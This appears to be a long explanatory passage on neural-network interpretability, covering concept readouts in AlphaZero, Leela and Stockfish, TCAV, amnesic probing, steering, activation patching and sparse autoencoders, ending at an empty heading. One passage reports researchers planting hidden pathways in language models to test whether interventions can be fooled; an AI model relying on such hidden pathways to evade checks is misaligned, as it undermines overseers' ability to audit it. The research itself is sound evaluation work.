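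It would also help to compare the readout of the total score with a baseline from a simpler, correlated concept, such as material. Pálsson and Björnsson attributed 57% of the variance in Stockfish 14.1's hand-crafted score to material. They used a different version of Stockfish and different positions, but a readout that tracked little besides material might still predict the total score fairly well.

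### What became readable, and where

For most concepts, scores stayed low at every depth until about 32,000 training steps. Later in training, scores rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off, typically by layer 10. For Stockfish's total score, R² was above 0.75 from layer 10 on in the trained network. This is a strong result for a network that was not trained on Stockfish's evaluation, although an R² of 0.75 still leaves a typical error half as large as the standard deviation of the score.

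McGrath and colleagues infer from the plateau that the network finishes computing the concepts on their list fairly early. The later layers may choose moves or compute something not on the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later searched the network for knowledge that people do not yet have.

Games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different training steps give some evidence that the timing is meaningful. Kramnik studied these games before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000 steps, and he judged that the later version had a solid grasp of material while the earlier one had only a crude grasp. He thought the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety. This evidence is loose because nearly everything about the network was improving at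 once.

The threats term behaved differently from the total score. Its R² was low, and first rose and then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. Yet readouts could detect particular threats, such as whether the playing side could capture the opponent's queen. The score for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move kept rising through the network, which suggests that later layers keep processing such threats. So AlphaZero apparently learned about threats despite the low R², but did not learn to add them up as Stockfish does.

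Other terms were readable from early layers but less so from later ones. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers. Imbalance was readable from early layers but not from the last one. Each block adds to the activations it receives, so a concept can become less readable only if later blocks cancel it, add larger variation that obscures it, or recode it in a form the readout cannot use. The scores do not show which happened. For imbalance, either of the first two is plausible, because the term contributed almost nothing when McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish's terms to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation.

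Readouts for some pawn concepts failed. Noisy labels cannot be the cause, because a program computes these concepts exactly. AlphaZero may not use the concepts as people define them, or the readout itself may be inadequate.

### How a sparse readout can miss a concept on a board

McGrath and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose one channel, which has one activation for each of the 64 squares, is 1 on the square where a capturable queen stands and 0 everywhere else. The network then represents the concept perfectly, and the sum of the activations is 1 if the opponent's queen can be captured and 0 if it can't. But a lasso penalty discourages using this sum, because it needs 64 weights instead of one.

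We can calculate the effect for a linear readout fitted by squared error. Suppose the queen can be captured in half of the examples and is equally likely to be on any square. By symmetry, the best readout gives all 64 activations the same weight w. The concept's variance is 1/4, so the readout minimises

(1 − w)² ÷ 4 + 64λw

which gives w = 1 − 128λ, and R² = 1 − (128λ)². If the network had also stored the answer in a single activation, the best weight on it alone would be 1 − 2λ, and R² would be 1 − (2λ)².

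| Penalty λ | R², marked square by square | R², one activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.008 the penalty sets all 64 weights to zero, so the concept appears to be absent. If the activations were standardised first, the readout from 64 squares would still incur about 11 times as much penalty as the readout from one activation, down from 64 times.

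Cross-validation will choose a smaller λ if that improves the predictions. But a smaller λ also lets the readout fit chance patterns in the layer's more than 16,000 other activations. Each square would supply only about 780 positive examples out of 100,000 positions, and the readout would have to learn the same rule separately for all 64 squares.

A simple remedy is to sum each channel over the board and add the 256 sums to the readout's inputs. The readout can then recover the capturable queen with one weight. If AlphaZero marks weak pawns square by square, the same change might also help the readout recover some of the pawn concepts. A large improvement from adding the sums would show that the penalty caused the original failure.

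### Composite and subjective concepts

Concepts such as king safety have no correct formula. Stockfish's programmers chose which dangers to include and how many points to give each one. AlphaZero may have learned about the same dangers but weigh them differently, in which case R² can fall below 1 even with unlimited data, as in the earlier arithmetic. It may also have learned about dangers that the formula omits.

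Even perfect agreement about the components would not guarantee an R² of 1, because some of Stockfish's formulas multiply them. Stockfish computes one value of each term for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and blends them according to how much material is left:

phased term = φ × middlegame value + (1 − φ) × endgame value

Here φ falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. Suppose an advantage x in passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, is worth 20x points in the middlegame and 100x in the endgame. Suppose also that x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that φ is independent of x and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A layer could store both x and φ exactly, but a linear readout cannot multiply them, so its best prediction is 60x. The term's variance is 60² + 80²/12 ≈ 4,133, of which the readout explains 3,600, so R² is 0.87. The missing 13% would come from the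 formula multiplying x by φ, even though the layer stores both.

Fitting separate readouts to the middlegame and endgame values avoids this loss. For king safety, one could also fit a readout to each ingredient, such as the number of pawns in front of the king. If the ingredients can be read out but the combined term cannot, the cause is probably how Stockfish's designers combined them.

### The largest errors

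McGrath and colleagues also examined individual positions where a readout went wrong. They chose the readout of Stockfish's total score at layer 10 after a million training steps, where it was most accurate. For each test position, they squared the difference between Stockfish's score and the readout's prediction, then looked at the positions above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000.

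In 12 of these, the readout's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, usually as the next step in an exchange.

#### Why Stockfish's score can ignore a capturable queen

Suppose material was equal until Black's queen took White's queen on a square that White guards. White will recapture on the next move, making material equal again. Stockfish's evaluation function scores only the pieces now on the board, so it puts White about nine pawns behind.

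Stockfish's evaluation function can leave exchanges to the search, which continues through sequences of captures before relying on the score. AlphaZero's search, as McGrath and colleagues describe it, runs its simulations to a fixed depth, so it may stop halfway through an exchange, and the network then has to evaluate the position as it stands. An evaluation that ignored the recapture would be badly wrong, so training should push the network to take the next few captures into account.

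The readout learned to predict Stockfish's score mainly from positions with no major exchange under way. In those positions, current material is nearly the same as material after the next captures, so activations that track material after the captures also predict current material. During a queen exchange, the two differ. A readout that relies on those activations might predict −2 where Stockfish gives −9, leaving a residual of −7.

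#### How much 12 positions can show

McGrath and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. In its favour, they report that they chose the positions by a fixed cutoff, and that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, not one picked from many plots because it was easy to explain.

The small number of positions is a limitation, but not the most serious one. All 12 outliers have a capturable queen, so the 95% lower confidence bound on the frequency of this feature among such outliers is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. The feature is therefore very probably common among them.

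It is harder to tell how common this would be if the network did not look ahead at all. A readout with an R² below 1 tends to underestimate the size of extreme scores. With an R² of 0.75 and a roughly linear relation, it would on average predict −6.75 for a position that Stockfish scores at −9. The largest errors will therefore tend to occur at extreme scores, whatever the layer represents.

In human games, extreme scores of this kind are often temporary. A player who loses a queen for nothing usually resigns soon, so many positions where White is a queen behind come from the middle of an exchange. If 90% of positions with equally extreme scores had a capturable black queen, there would be a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that 12 chosen at random would all have one. The pattern could then be due more to when people resign than to what AlphaZero has learned.

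To separate these explanations, we could compare two groups of positions with similar Stockfish scores. White would be a queen behind in both groups but able to recapture only in the first. If the layer takes exchanges into account, the readout should favour White much more in the first group. If the readout merely underestimates extreme scores, its errors should be about the same in both.

Another test is to restate the concept, as Nanda did for Othello. Stockfish can compute its score after playing out all immediate captures. If AlphaZero's layers mainly represent positions after exchanges, a readout of that score should have a higher R² than a readout of the static score. This test would use all 30,000 positions instead of 15.

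Even if the explanation is right, it may account for little of the total error. If each outlier had 100 times the average squared residual, 15 of them would contribute only 5% of the residual loss. The positions are a good reason to investigate whether AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate some positions differently, but they cannot show that such differences account for most of the gap between 0.75 and 1.

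### Stockfish's own neural network

Stockfish later replaced its hand-crafted evaluation with a small neural network. Version 14.1 could still use either, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare the two within one engine. They sampled 100,000 positions from data generated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained the same way as AlphaZero.

They first ran a regression in the opposite direction from a readout, predicting the network's score from the 13 hand-crafted terms. The terms explained less than 50% of the score's variance. They divided the explained variance among the terms using Shapley values. A term's Shapley value is the average increase in R² when that term is added to the regression, taken over many possible orders of adding the terms.

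| Term | Share of hand-crafted score | Share of network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win. These Shapley values should add up to R². Over all 13 terms, they add up to 1 for the hand-crafted score, as expected, but to 0.75 for the network's score, which is inconsistent with its R² of below 0.5. The differences between terms are probably more reliable than the total.

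Pálsson and Björnsson then fitted ridge readouts to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. Every term was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. R² for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while R² for space barely changed. Material was the most readable term, and threats and king safety were the least.

They argue that the network nevertheless evaluates king safety well, and that the residual is large because its method is better than the hand-crafted one. They examined by hand positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. The hand-crafted function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, while the network's evaluation more realistically reflected whether the attack would succeed. Stockfish did become much stronger when it switched to a neural network, initially by 80 Elo points, and a later version dropped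 the hand-crafted evaluation altogether.

This supports the idea that a large residual can reflect a flaw in the designed concept. The evidence is not conclusive, because Pálsson and Björnsson picked positions where the evaluations disagreed and judged them qualitatively. A stronger test would be to rewrite the king-safety function so that it no longer exaggerates attacks, then check whether its R² rises on new positions.

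The linear readout may also have missed some of what the network represents. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. As training went on, the reconstructed positions contained more information about whether White had a queen. That information had to pass through the most compressed layer, but of the three kinds of readout he tried there, only a neural network detected the increase. Ridge regression, which is linear, did not. Stockfish's network is small and compresses its positions heavily, so a low linear R² there is weaker evidence that a concept is absent than it would be in a wide layer.

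The comparison is also relevant to AlphaZero's queen exchanges. Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's network could recognise forks (attacks on two pieces at once), coming pawn promotions and mating attacks without any search. They understand McGrath and colleagues to attribute such abilities in AlphaZero to learning moves and evaluations together. Stockfish's network learns only to evaluate, so learning to choose moves cannot be necessary. A search that stops in the middle of exchanges also seems unnecessary, because Stockfish's search plays them out. A network may learn to anticipate threats simply because threats help predict who is winning.

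### The same concepts in later studies

Researchers still use Stockfish 8's terms, though not always as targets for a readout. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a version of Leela with 15 transformer layers. They worked out which moves Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer, then measured how those choices would change a Stockfish term:

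preference for c = Σ over legal moves of (probability of the move) × (c after the move − c before it)

For example, if a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, and later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's own side safe.

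This method describes the moves instead of the activations, so it does not require the layer to store king safety linearly, or at all. It still depends on Stockfish's definitions, and Sandmann and colleagues call the terms proxies because how Leela assesses safety is unknown. They also compute each term immediately after a single move, which brings back the problem of unfinished exchanges. If a queen takes a defended pawn, the material score rises by a pawn, even though the opponent can then take the queen.

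*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tracks human concepts through the layers of another chess transformer and describes a shift from recognisable patterns to "alien representations". AlphaZero's material score becomes harder to read out with depth, which is a reason for caution about that description. When a readout stops working in later layers, the network may have moved to a concept that people lack, but it may also have spread a familiar one over more activations or combined it with something else.

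Breaking broad concepts into specific ones makes these possibilities easier to distinguish. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 yes-or-no chess concepts, 40 of which follow those of McGrath and colleagues. To describe threats in more detail, it adds 128 concepts about the control of individual squares and four about the safety of kings and queens. A failed readout for one of these concepts points to a particular gap, whereas a low R² for Stockfish's threats term could come from any of the attacks the term includes or from the points it assigns to them.

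## Testing whether the network uses what the readout finds

Suppose the later layers of the restaurant-review network compute the number of stars as

stars = 1 + 2h₁ + 2h₂

where h₁ and h₂ again record whether the reviewer liked the food and the service. A third activation, h₃, is 1 when the review mentions parking. A linear readout of parking has an R² of 1, but changing h₃ never changes the stars. Now suppose the later layers also subtract half a star from mixed reviews, which takes one extra nonlinear unit. A linear readout of "mixed" still has an R² of 0, although the output now depends on it.

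The residual doesn't depend on the later layers, so testing whether the network uses a concept requires measuring how the output responds to changes in the activations. Researchers can calculate the output's slope along the concept's direction, remove that direction, add more of it, or swap in activations from another input.

### Slopes along a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To learn whether an image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, a researcher collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations at one layer. The concept vector v has length 1, stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards the striped side. For each picture of a zebra,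 the slope of the zebra score along v is

S = ∇g(h) · v

where g is the function that later layers apply to the activations h to get the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive slope. In the first version of the review network, the gradient of the stars is (2, 2, 0), so the slope is 2 along the direction for service and 0 along the direction for parking.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. If the later layers were exactly linear, the slope along such a vector would be the same for every picture, and the TCAV score would nearly always be 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

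This check protects against accidental vectors but not confounded ones, because every refit uses the same concept pictures. If most of the striped pictures show animals, a vector for "animal" could pass. Vectors can pick up associated content, as Kim and colleagues found when they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector and the top three were all pinstripes.

The score also uses only the sign of each slope, so a negligible effect counts as much as a large one. And a slope describes only very small changes. For example, a ReLU unit that is switched off has a slope of zero, even if a larger change would switch it on.

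### Removing a concept's directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made a larger change. They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property to the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They then deleted the directions the classifier used. For a single direction u of length 1, this means replacing h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

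They fitted a new classifier to what remained, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the step that predicts words, which was about 94% accurate before any removal. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

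| Property | Directions removed | Readout accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
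| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that the network carries but does not need at this point. Readouts found them well above the baseline, yet removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers. But when they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

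The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT has 768 activations per word, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. Removal by repeated classifiers deletes every direction that helps to predict the property, including directions that mainly carry something correlated with it. For parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions, but Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, found that a small neural network needed at most 10 dimensions of BERT's activations to come within five points of its best accuracy. Hernandez and Andreas also ran a more selective test, altering the last layer in ways that selectively damaged BERT's handling of agreement between nouns and verbs.

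Removal also deletes only the information a linear classifier can detect, so a later layer might still compute the concept from what remains. "Mixed review" has no linear direction to delete.

Elazar and colleagues report that readout accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing a property. Six properties are too few to establish this, and raw accuracy is a poor measure of readability when one label is very common. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from each readout's accuracy, the rank correlation rises from roughly zero to 0.77. The phrase boundaries still show that a readable property can be unimportant, but the table does not show that readability and importance are unrelated in general.

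### Adding a direction

Instead of removing a direction, researchers can add a multiple of it, h′ = h + αv, as Nanda and colleagues did to flip Othello discs. In language models, this is called steering.

The readout's weight vector is often the wrong direction to add to the activations. In the earlier example, the activations were (cat + happy, happy) and the readout of "cat" had weights (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises "cat" by 2 but also lowers "happy" by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises "cat" alone. If the two concepts are independent, a researcher can find (1, 0) by taking the mean activations of inputs with a cat and subtracting the mean activations of inputs without one.

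*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a similar pattern in three language models. The best direction for reading a concept differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference in means. A failure to steer along a readout's weights is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the concept.

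Part of the mismatch comes from directions that help the readout but hardly affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted readouts to the directions with the largest downstream effect. Steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while the readouts' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a readout of truthfulness into features from a sparse autoencoder. Deleting the features most aligned with the readout's weights seldom changed the model's behaviour. Deleting features chosen for both alignment and activity changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often.

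#### Steering towards an answer that decoders cannot read

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for the opposite mismatch in six language models and 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each of the 72 model-task pairs, Nadaf took the mean activations for prompts with worked examples, subtracted the mean for prompts without them, and added the difference to the model's activations on new prompts without examples. This often made the model perform the task.

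Nadaf tested whether the answer was already readable without steering by applying the model's own output step to each intermediate layer, a method called the logit lens. The lens succeeded if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In 10 combinations, steering was right more than 10% of the time, while the lens did not exceed 10% at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% and the lens 5.6%.

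The logit lens has no fitted weights, so these failures don't show that an ordinary linear readout would fail. Nadaf also trained a small neural network on the activations, with shuffled answers as a control. This network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in one version of Gemma, its top ten guesses included the right letter 91% of the time, against 35% for the control. In the other five, it did not clearly beat its control.

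Nadaf concludes that the added vector works as an instruction to perform the task, not as the answer. In support of this, the output step turns the vectors into incoherent lists of words even for tasks where steering works more than 90% of the time. If Nadaf is right, the decoders targeted the wrong concept, and a readout of which task the model is performing might succeed on the same activations.

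Some of the gap may also come from the scoring. On the capitals task, steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the first test but could fail the second. The capitals results in Llama suggest this, because even after steering the lens never exceeded 7.8%, although at the last layer it gives the model's own next-token prediction. Scoring both methods on the same token would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

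### Swapping activations: look-ahead in Leela

Researchers can also use activation patching, which replaces part of the activations for one input with those from another input at the same place. This method needs no fitted direction, and it inserts values that the network produced.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used such swaps to test whether Leela's network, run without search, has already computed the third move (its own next move after the opponent's reply) when it chooses the first. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output.

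Leela keeps a separate activation vector for each square. Jenner and colleagues ran it on the original board but inserted the vector from the altered board at one square in one layer. They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, where the odds of a move with probability p are p/(1 − p). At layer 10, swapping the vector at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, swapping the vector at the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

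The swap shows that something on that square matters, but not what it is. A readout filled this gap. It scored each square y as a candidate for the third move's landing square:

score(y) = (Uh_y) · (Vh₁) + constant

Here h₁ is the activation vector of the square where the first move lands, and U and V are fitted matrices. The readout is linear in each of the two squares' activations, but it multiplies them together. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a readout fitted to an untrained copy of Leela.

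Jenner and colleagues modelled the readout on one of Leela's attention heads, components that move information between squares. A single number in that head controls the flow of information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The readout, the swaps and this deletion all give evidence of the same information on the same square, and together they make a much stronger case than any one of them alone.

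The evidence comes only from hard puzzles that Leela solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. How often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions is unknown.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to Leela's fifth and seventh moves. Readouts were less accurate for later moves, but the one for the seventh move was still more accurate than one from an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

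Readouts could recover where the opponent's replies would land, but swapping those squares had no clear direct effect when no other move landed on them. Leela may still use the replies. As Jenner and colleagues point out, suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move any worse. A better test would use a tempting move that fails only because of one reply. If Leela uses the information about that reply, disrupting that information should make the tempting move more likely.

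### Do more readable concepts matter more?

In games, researchers can measure a concept's importance directly by seeing how much worse a program plays without it. For *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every position that contained a particular concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one.

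Leaving out positions where only one side had a queen lowered playing strength by 31.6 Elo points. The drop was 21.7 points for a pair of bishops, 11.7 for a pair of rooks, 10.0 for a pair of knights and 6.7 for bishops on opposite colours. A deliberately irrelevant concept, exactly five pawns on dark squares, gave a drop of 1.8 points, which was not significant.

The accuracy of linear readouts from the normal network correlated with these costs at 0.69. With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. Readouts found the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the cost for the bishop pair was twice as large. When Pálsson and Björnsson used the accuracies to predict the cost of each concept from the other five, the average error was 9.6 points. Always guessing the mean of the other five would have given an average error of 10.2 points,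 so the accuracies barely improved the predictions.

A better predictor of a concept's importance was how much less accurate a readout was on the network trained without the concept than on the normal network. This difference correlated with importance at 0.83 for linear readouts and 0.92 for small neural networks used as readouts. Measuring it takes a lot of compute, since every concept requires training a new network. The loss in Elo also reflects what the network gains from training on those positions, including any related knowledge. It does not show whether the normal network relies on the activations that the readout uses.

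In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues instead paired each readout with a test of behaviour. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain across the board. Their nine concepts were patterns taught to beginners. One, the bridge, is a pair of pieces that can connect through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

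For each concept, they fitted linear readouts to 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells in the same random way on every board, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They also built 100 boards per concept on which the program would win only if it used the pattern correctly. They repeated both tests at 21 points in training.

By the end of training, the program could use all the helpful patterns, and readouts found most of them far more accurately than in the control. Readouts were less accurate for "dead" cells, which cannot affect the outcome, and the program still wasted moves on these cells in 25% of the tests.

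The program's behaviour began to improve before the readouts did. The program uses a search as well as a network, and Lovering and colleagues think the search discovers the patterns first and the network learns them later by imitating it. The early improvement therefore may not mean that the network was acting on concepts its readouts missed. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they could not show that the program failed on a particular board because its network did not represent the pattern there.

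### States the network never visits

Interventions can create activations that no real input would produce. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and on real inputs the point (h₁, h₂) always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. A unit in the next layer computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). On real inputs h₁ + h₂ is at most √2 ≈ 1.41, so the unit always outputs 0. If an intervention combines h₁ from an input at (1, 0) with h₂ from an input at (0, 1), the activations become (1, 1) and the unit outputs 0.5. If that output makes the answer the researcher predicted more likely, the intervention will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on real inputs.

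Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single activations will eventually move them outside the region they naturally occupy, unless that region is a box aligned with the activation axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

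According to the paper, moving activations outside their natural region is harmless if the change lies along directions that later layers ignore. It also matters less if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, not that the network normally controls it that way. For other cases, the paper proposes a training penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones.

However, an intervention that stays close to natural activations may still work through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they tried to identify these interventions by their distance from natural activations. Two common distance measures did worse than chance, with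 an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46. If anything, interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

Methods that search for a direction that produces the desired answer were especially vulnerable. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, one such method relied mainly on those pathways for 81% to 100% of its successes.

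Researchers have disagreed about how often hidden pathways matter in ordinary networks. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successful interventions on a verb-agreement task relied heavily on such units.

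The low rate is reassuring only about pathways that involve units outside their range. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those where each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Until a better check exists, an intervention along a direction chosen without reference to the output, such as a difference in means, is safer evidence than one along a direction optimised to produce the expected answer.

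## Comparison with methods that need no list of concepts

A linear readout can test only a concept that somebody has thought to write down. Even if a hundred readouts all have a high R², the layer may represent thousands of other things, including some that people have no name for. Reverse R² measures how much of the layer's variance the list of concepts misses, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

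With other methods, researchers start from the activations and name the concepts afterwards. The most prominent of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, which is designed to break each activation vector into a few meaningful parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher records one layer's activations for many unlabeled inputs and chooses how many directions the autoencoder may use. There are usually many more directions than activations in the layer, to allow for superposition. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) used 12,288 directions for layers of 768 activations in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*.

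For each input, the autoencoder first computes one coefficient per direction:

zⱼ = max(0, uⱼ·h + aⱼ)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its coefficient, and a constant vector m:

ĥ = m + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Training adjusts uⱼ, aⱼ, dⱼ and m to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero on any given input. Each dⱼ must have length 1, since otherwise tiny coefficients paired with very long directions could make the penalty small.

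Researchers call the coefficients latents. To interpret a latent, they look at the inputs on which it is largest. If these are all restaurant reviews that mention parking, they might label the latent "parking". The label is a hypothesis that needs testing on other inputs.

The penalty also makes the latents too small. If the true coefficient is v and only one latent is active, the loss is (v − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = v − λ/2. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest coefficients, or by computing whether a latent is active separately from how large it is.

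### Unexplained activations and unexplained concepts

A readout's residual is the part of a concept that the readout fails to predict, while a sparse autoencoder's residual, h − ĥ, is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Either residual can be small while the other is large.

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, and one of them is exactly the king-safety score. An autoencoder that rebuilt the other 99 perfectly and dropped this one would explain 99% of the variance. A readout of king safety would have an R² of 1 from the original activations and 0 from the rebuilt ones. An autoencoder that rebuilt only king safety would explain just 1% of the variance, but a readout of king safety from its output would still have an R² of 1.

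More generally, for any readout weights w,

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

Using the rebuilt activations therefore changes the readout only through the part of the residual along w. A concept stored along a low-variance direction needs large weights, so even a small residual can ruin its readout.

The latents can be more useful than the reconstructed activations. In the earlier example where two rare features shared one activation, h = f₁ − f₂, a linear readout of either feature had an R² of 0.5. An autoencoder with the directions +1 and −1 could produce the latents max(0, h) and max(0, −h), which recover both features almost perfectly. This is the main theoretical reason to expect latents to recover features better than a linear readout from the activations.

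In practice, the unexplained part is often large. For one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a formula fitted to autoencoders with N directions:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

The formula gives 0.31 for 16,384 directions and 0.22 for a million. It never falls below 0.186, but that limit is an extrapolation and may not apply to other methods.

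A small residual would not prove that the autoencoder had found the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. But a third design recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting.

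The variance that an autoencoder explains may also matter little to the network. In another case that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for the region around one high-variance direction, but disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve the output instead of the activations used only two latents for that region.

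### Why one concept can become several latents

The sparsity penalty can favour dividing concepts in a way that people would not choose. Suppose a layer represents praise along a direction w₁ and praise for dessert along an orthogonal direction w₂. Any review that praises the dessert also contains praise, so its activations are w₁ + w₂.

For a review that praises the dessert, an autoencoder with the directions w₁ and w₂ would need two latents of size 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. With the directions w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2, it would need only one latent of size √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but in the second, the "praise" latent is zero whenever a review praises the dessert, which researchers call absorption.

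If half of the reviews contain no praise, a quarter praise only other things and a quarter praise the dessert, the "praise" latent alone predicts whether a review contains praise with an R² of 1/3. A linear readout from both latents has an R² of 1. A search for the single latent that best matches a concept can therefore miss a concept that the latents together contain in full.

Absorption also occurs in language models. Shi and colleagues report that training nested groups of latents lowered the absorption score in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 on a test with latents for the first letter of a word. In this design, the smallest group has to reconstruct the activations without the more specialised latents. Explained variance fell by two percentage points.

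### Comparisons on named concepts

If an autoencoder has already found a concept, a readout from its latents should need very few labelled examples, because one weight could be enough. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data from a different distribution. Shi and colleagues report that classifiers fitted to the latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations in all four settings, though they did better on some individual datasets. Davis and colleagues add that Kantamneni's team traced some earlier successes of autoencoders to weak baselines, such as taking the maximum of each raw activation over all tokens.

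#### New combinations of concepts

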